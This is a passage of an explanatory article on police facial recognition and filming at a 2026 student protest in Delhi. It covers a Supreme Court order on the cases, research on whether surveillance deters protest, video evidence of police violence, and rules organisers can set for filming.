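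The government had promised CJP leaders on 25 July to withdraw the cases, but police can normally close an FIR only by submitting a report, which a magistrate may reject. So on 1 September the Supreme Court used Article 142 of the Constitution, which lets it make any order needed for "complete justice". It quashed the FIRs that Delhi Police and four states had listed, closed any others in the country over the protests of 20 to 25 July, and barred new ones (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Across Country Over Student Protests; Bars Future FIRs*).

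The court made one exception, allowing Delhi Police to register a single FIR against the 2,873 people on their list. Under the order, as quoted in Prokerala's *SC quashes FIRs over July 20-25 student protests across country* (2026), this FIR must be "strictly confined" to bodily harm and destruction of property. The people on the list can still use every legal remedy against it.

Police put the 2,873 people on the list because of their records and their apparent presence at the protests. Some accounts make the list sound more incriminating, including The Leaflet's *Supreme Court Quashes FIRs Against Jantar Mantar Protesters*, which describes them as people accused of violence or property damage at the protests. Vrinda Grover, a lawyer for protesters, told the court that they were only "prima facie present", with no initial evidence that they had committed an offence there, according to Supreme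 Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*. Chief Justice Surya Kant made a similar point, saying "We don't say they are offenders", and ordered the government to file the list.

The exception has several weaknesses. Investigations normally start with an offence, but here police would start with a list of people and look for offences they may have committed. If two protesters threw stones side by side, police could also prosecute the one with an old record while the order protects the other.

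Being at the site is also weak evidence of involvement in violence there. Police flagged people from 20 to 26 July, but the main clashes took place on 20 July. Someone whose face matched on 25 July may not have been near Parliament during the clashes. The newspaper check that found at least 25 of those flagged were in jail was published a few days after the order.

The size of the exception is also hard to reconcile with the police's affidavit, which limited the follow-up investigation to people on the list with records of serious offences. Two weeks later, the government asked for permission to proceed against all 2,873 people on the list, saying they all had serious antecedents.

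The order does not decide whether the facial recognition was lawful. The judges said it would not affect the pending challenge (Mohanty, 2026, *NEET stir*) and should not serve as a precedent. But in practice it lets police use the results before any court has examined the method.

A later win for Rahim might not undo that. Indian courts generally admit relevant evidence even when the authorities obtained it unlawfully, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Pooran Mal v. Director of Inspection* (1974). Courts have made exceptions since *Puttaswamy*. In 2019 the Bombay High Court ordered the destruction of phone recordings that investigators had made without legal grounds. Rahim is asking for a similar order, with an exception for data that police need to prosecute a specific offence.

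Rahim's case does not appear to have reached judgment by early December 2026, and there is no public confirmation that police have registered the new FIR. If they register it, someone on the list could challenge it and ask to see the match, the score and the stored photograph. That might bring the system's reliability before a judge sooner than the constitutional case does.

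## Does filming deter protesters or protect them?

Filming can both deter and protect protesters. Many people fear being identified at a protest, and two studies from China link police facial recognition to less unrest. Nobody has measured how many people stayed away from Jantar Mantar because of cameras. Videos of the violence on 20 July contradicted police denials, but filming did not prevent the violence.

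### Do people stay away?

Apar Gupta of the IFF told Rebelo that if people can secretly film protesters and mock them online, "fewer will show up". A camera that nobody notices can deter people only later, once they have seen a clip like the one of Shubnam and begin to wonder whether a stranger in glasses is filming them.

The CJP's founder, Abhijeet Dipke, said that people were scared to speak five years ago but "are no longer afraid", according to Nieman Reports' *Student Uprisings in India Short-Circuit an Outdated Media Machine*. Neither Gupta, who was arguing for privacy, nor Dipke, who was promoting a movement, offered any figures.

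Protesters have described their fear of being filmed. For Feminism in India's *Watched, But Not Deterred* (2026), Rashi Choudhary interviewed five women who had been at Jantar Mantar. Amisha, a university student, hid her face on 20 July because she thought her politically conservative family would see her online. Once police began beating students, she stopped caring about the cameras. Another woman, preparing for the civil service exam, wore a mask because she feared police recordings could count against her selection.

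Choudhary concludes that surveillance did not deter these women, but she interviewed only women who had attended, not those who had stayed at home.

### What surveys and experiments show

The largest Indian survey on the subject is Common Cause's *Status of Policing in India Report 2023*. The organisation and the research programme Lokniti interviewed 9,779 people face to face in 12 states and territories. Of these, 61% thought it at least somewhat justified to use facial recognition to identify people protesting against the government or its laws, and 24% opposed it. Yet nearly two in three feared legal action if they posted a political or social opinion that offended some group.

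Poorer people were less likely to support surveillance. Earlier surveys had found that the poor, Muslims, Dalits (castes that others once treated as untouchable) and Adivasis (indigenous peoples) trusted the police least. These results describe attitudes and don't show how many people had avoided a protest.

In June 2026, TechBuzz News (2026) reported on an American poll commissioned by a camera vendor. In it, 19% of respondents said they had skipped a political rally or protest in the previous six months because they felt unsafe or feared confrontation or intimidation, and 63% worried that facial recognition could be used to monitor them at a protest or political meeting. The 19% had not necessarily stayed away because of cameras, and some may have had no firm plan to go.

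Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested whether surveillance itself keeps people quiet by randomly dividing 5,025 people in Kazakhstan into three groups before an online survey. One group read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. The surveillance message lowered the response rate to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. The encryption message had no detectable effect.

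The change in behaviour was small, but it was measured. If protests work the same way, surveillance may deter well-informed people most, and reassurances from organisers may not bring them back. But students may be less willing to miss a protest than to leave a question blank, because staying at home means giving up a chance to be heard.

A 2025 study in Big Data & Society, based on observation of protests in The Hague and long interviews with activists, police officers and others, found that surveillance technology discouraged protest. Activists and police also adapted to it, sometimes by becoming extremely open and sometimes by becoming extremely cautious.

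A much wider study for the United Nations drew testimonies from 152 activists, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026), by the UN expert who led the study, describes evidence from 84 countries and territories. Activists in nearly every region told her that they now assume someone is watching them. Friends, donors and even relatives may keep their distance for fear of guilt by association. This testimony explains how surveillance can weaken a movement between protests, but it cannot show how common the effect is among ordinary protesters.

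### What happened to the number of protests

Police often buy technology in response to unrest, so researchers cannot measure its effect simply by comparing places with more and less of it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to get around part of this problem. They worked out which local weather conditions made unrest in China more likely when there was unrest elsewhere. They then checked whether such weather led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more facial recognition.

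An increase of one standard deviation in a local police force's stock of facial recognition, a typical difference between places, reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by a quarter. When police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by about half. Facial recognition bought by other parts of government did not reduce it, which suggests that police use of the technology mattered.

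The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a statistical margin from almost no reduction to about half. No one controlled the weather, but local governments chose how much technology to buy, so other differences between places could explain some of the result.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, separates the effects of cameras from those of facial recognition. The study used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. They reduced protests only within about 200 metres in the most heavily monitored places, and some protests may have just moved a block or two away.

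The researchers argue that facial recognition mainly helps the authorities find organisers before a protest grows, rather than scaring off everyone who might join. The results are therefore of limited use for understanding Delhi, where police used the technology at an established protest ground after the movement had become famous. Both Chinese studies also count events, so they cannot measure how many people stayed away from a protest that went ahead.

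The case that surveillance provokes people into protesting is weaker than it first appeared. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski 2022) found that communities in Communist Poland with more secret police officers protested more but committed less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski (2024) then corrected errors in their main causal analysis. The estimated effect on protest fell by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant, while the reduction in sabotage remained. They note that the corrected analysis uses few observations and that other parts of their study still support a link with protest.

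### Why the size of the CJP protest does not settle the question

The CJP sit-in grew under heavy surveillance. In Rebelo's article for the Reuters Institute, Saurabh Shukla, co-founder of the independent news outlet The Red Mike, remembers only about 50 people at the site on 22 or 23 June. By 20 July there were tens of thousands. William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had sat the cancelled medical entrance exam, attended regularly, though he told Inzamam and Kar that he "always felt watched" (*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, 2026).

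This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that surveillance would empty the protest ground, but it does not show that everyone who wanted to come did so. Suppose 50,000 people wanted to march and fear of cameras kept 10,000 of them at home. The streets would still have looked full, and nobody counting the crowd could have known that anyone had stayed away.

The crowd also grew for reasons unrelated to cameras, including anger at the police for taking the hunger striker Sonam Wangchuk away by force. Police installed the four facial-recognition units at the entrances only after the march, so the turnout on 20 July is not evidence of how people responded to them.

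*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to speak against the likely punishment. When the authorities can see everything, the boldest people defy them openly and everyone else keeps completely quiet. The model is not evidence about Delhi, but it helps to explain how a defiant crowd and widespread fear can exist together, and why interviewing the bold cannot reveal how many others were silent.

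### Who has most to lose?

A video from a trans rights protest can permanently out a trans person, while a video from the CJP protest shows only that many of the students in it were angry about exam leaks. A trans person outed this way may have more to fear from relatives than from the police. Ujjwal Singh's household threw them out after videos mocking them went viral.

Students often depend on their parents for money and on their colleges for a degree. According to BOOM, the alleged threats were to send protesters' photographs to their parents, colleges and future employers. Colleges can also watch protesters themselves. ThePrint's *Meta glasses, locked gates* (2026) reports that in April 2026 students at Lady Shri Ram College in Delhi alleged that members of the administration had worn Ray-Ban Meta glasses around a campus protest. College staff may not need facial recognition to identify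 students, because they may already know them.

Employees face similar risks. According to Feminism in India, Mohit Bhardwaj, an assistant professor in the northern city of Bareilly, alleges that his college dismissed him without notice or a proper inquiry for joining the protest. Even if the college had a different reason, his case would worry other employees, because they cannot know whether their own employers would object to them protesting.

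After women insulted the prime minister on camera, supporters of the ruling party published their personal details online and threatened them with rape, according to the Reuters Institute article. Because these details were public, the authorities did not need to identify the women themselves.

The facial recognition was meant to find people with police records. The Supreme Court's order of 1 September let police open a new case against the people on their list but barred new cases against other protesters. Someone with an old record who wants to protest peacefully therefore has a stronger reason to stay at home than a student with no record.

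Software that looks for unusual behaviour may put disabled protesters at additional risk, because it could mistake their movements or equipment for something suspicious. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* raises this concern but acknowledges that there is still little evidence of how such tools affect protesters.

A crowd can stay large even as the people in it change. If filming keeps away those with the most to lose, the people who still attend may be safer on average but less representative of those the cause affects. This would matter particularly at a trans rights protest, where a small crowd could lead politicians to underestimate how many people oppose the law.

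### What videos proved on 20 July

Without cameras, the public would have had to choose between the protesters' account and the police account. Amnesty International verified 17 videos filmed in central Delhi that day. Two show an officer of the Rapid Action Force, a paramilitary riot unit, firing a shotgun into the crowd. Two others show protesters with wounds consistent with birdshot, a hunting round that scatters small metal pellets. In eight videos, officers strike peaceful protesters with lathis, the long batons that Indian police carry. Another shows an officer using an electric shock baton.

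Delhi Police called the reports of pellet injuries "completely false and misleading" and threatened legal action against people who spread rumours. Later, an internal inquiry by the paramilitary force that includes the riot unit reportedly found that its personnel had fired at least seven rounds containing metal pellets.

Police also dismissed a video of a baton fitted with nails as unrelated to the protest. Alphonso and Das (2026), in *Batons With Nails*, traced it to Upendra Gaur, who was preparing for the civil service exam and had filmed it that day. They also obtained a longer video of the same scene from another protester, a minor. Its metadata, the details a device stores with a file, gave the time as 4.33 pm on 20 July, and its GPS coordinates matched the place. This showed that the police were wrong about where the video came from, though Alphonso and Das point out that it did not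 establish who had put the nails in the baton or whether an officer had used it.

Video also drew attention to the violence. The YouTuber Samdish Bhatia's film of officers beating protesters has had more than six million views. Sandeep Lamba, the officer filmed slapping a woman during the march, lost his posting at the protest site within three days, though Rebelo does not say whether the video was the reason.

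Despite the publicity, not one officer in Delhi had been held accountable a month after the march, according to Amnesty International. Officers also used force in front of the many cameras. Some may have held back because people were filming, but nobody can tell from the videos how much worse the violence would otherwise have been.

The same footage can also harm protesters, because a video that identifies a violent officer may also identify everyone standing nearby. Shukla hesitated to show people throwing stones at the police, fearing it would ruin the movement, but decided to broadcast the footage. The broadcast was honest reporting, and it also gave police images they could search.

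### What would a ban on hidden cameras do?

Some reporters at the CJP protest worked more easily with discreet equipment. Vipul Kumar of the news site The Wire used a phone, a monopod and a small microphone. Kumar told the Reuters Institute that protesters heckled anyone carrying a traditional microphone with a logo, because they associated it with pro-government television. They did not bother reporters who used small collar or Bluetooth microphones.

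This is a good argument for equipment that does not attract attention, but a weak one for secret filming. The microphones were discreet, while a phone on a stand is easy to see.

The accounts of the 20 July footage that mention equipment describe phones, a cameraman's camera and CCTV, not smart glasses. A ban on camera glasses alone would probably have kept little of this evidence from the public. It might keep back more in future if more people own them, because glasses leave the hands free and are harder for an officer to knock away than a phone.

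A ban on all covert filming would be much more harmful. Neeraj Jha, editor of the news outlet Molitics, told Alphonso and Das that he began recording police violence on his phone and identified himself as a journalist, but officers pushed him into a van and took him to a police station. People who expect this treatment have good reason to hide a camera. Police would also enforce the ban, so an officer could accuse almost anyone holding a phone at waist height of filming secretly.

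Another problem with banning wearable cameras is that the ban would cover police body cameras unless the law exempted them. With an exemption, police could still record with wearable cameras while protesters could not.

A narrower law could target people who secretly film a private individual and publish the footage to humiliate them, while expressly protecting anyone who records police officers on duty. It would not have stopped Parley from switching on his glasses, but it would have given Shubnam a clearer claim afterwards.

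### What protest organisers can do

Organisers can set their own rules without waiting for Parliament. These work mainly on people who are willing to follow them.

| Rule | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| No-filming zone | Casual filming of people who are not out, resting or getting medical help | Police cameras, hidden cameras and zoom lenses outside the zone |
| Consent before close-ups | Well-meaning reporters and protesters exposing someone by accident | Hostile creators, wide shots and misleading edits of an interview |
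| Blurring faces before posting | Viewers and software recognising a face in that copy | Identification from clothes or voice, and anyone else's footage |

A no-filming zone works best if it is small and clearly marked. Applying it to the whole site would discourage the people most likely to record police violence. Organisers could also agree in advance that the rule ends as soon as officers use force.

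Organisers could ask their own photographers to wear something recognisable, so that volunteers could look more closely at anyone else who was filming. Police did this at a CJP protest in June, where about two dozen police photographers wore orange vests with their role printed on the back, according to ThePrint. But police may not have worn vests every time they filmed. On a visit before 20 July, Choudhary saw a man in civilian clothes filming demonstrators, and protesters later identified him as linked to the police.

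Asking for consent is practical in an interview but not in a moving crowd. Consent also protects people only if the person filming keeps their word, as Harshit Singh discovered when a friendly reporter published a mocking edit. Officers on duty should not be able to veto being filmed, because anyone filming misconduct would then need permission from the person committing it.

Blurring has to cover more than faces. Tharien told Inzamam and Kar that police at a metro station recognised students from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. A solid block over the whole person is safer than a light blur over the face, which software can sometimes defeat. Putting on a mask before filming starts also helps, but it can fail. A reporter at the CJP protest pulled down a protester's face covering while filming him and accused him of violence.

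Livestreams are the hardest footage to make safe because there is little time to hide anyone's identity. During protests in Portland, Oregon, in 2020, police streamed close-ups of protesters' faces and shoes on Twitter. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that American constitutional law probably requires police to blur peaceful protesters and avoid such close-ups. Organisers who stream their own protests can expose people in the same way, so keeping the camera on the stage or the police line is safer.

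Protecting faces can conflict with preserving evidence. A blurred copy without location data is safer to post, but Alphonso and Das needed the original time and coordinates to show that the police were wrong about the baton video. Someone who films violence can do both by keeping the untouched file and publishing a separate, blurred copy. The original shows everyone's face, so it is safer with a lawyer or a trusted newsroom than on a phone that police could seize at the next protest.
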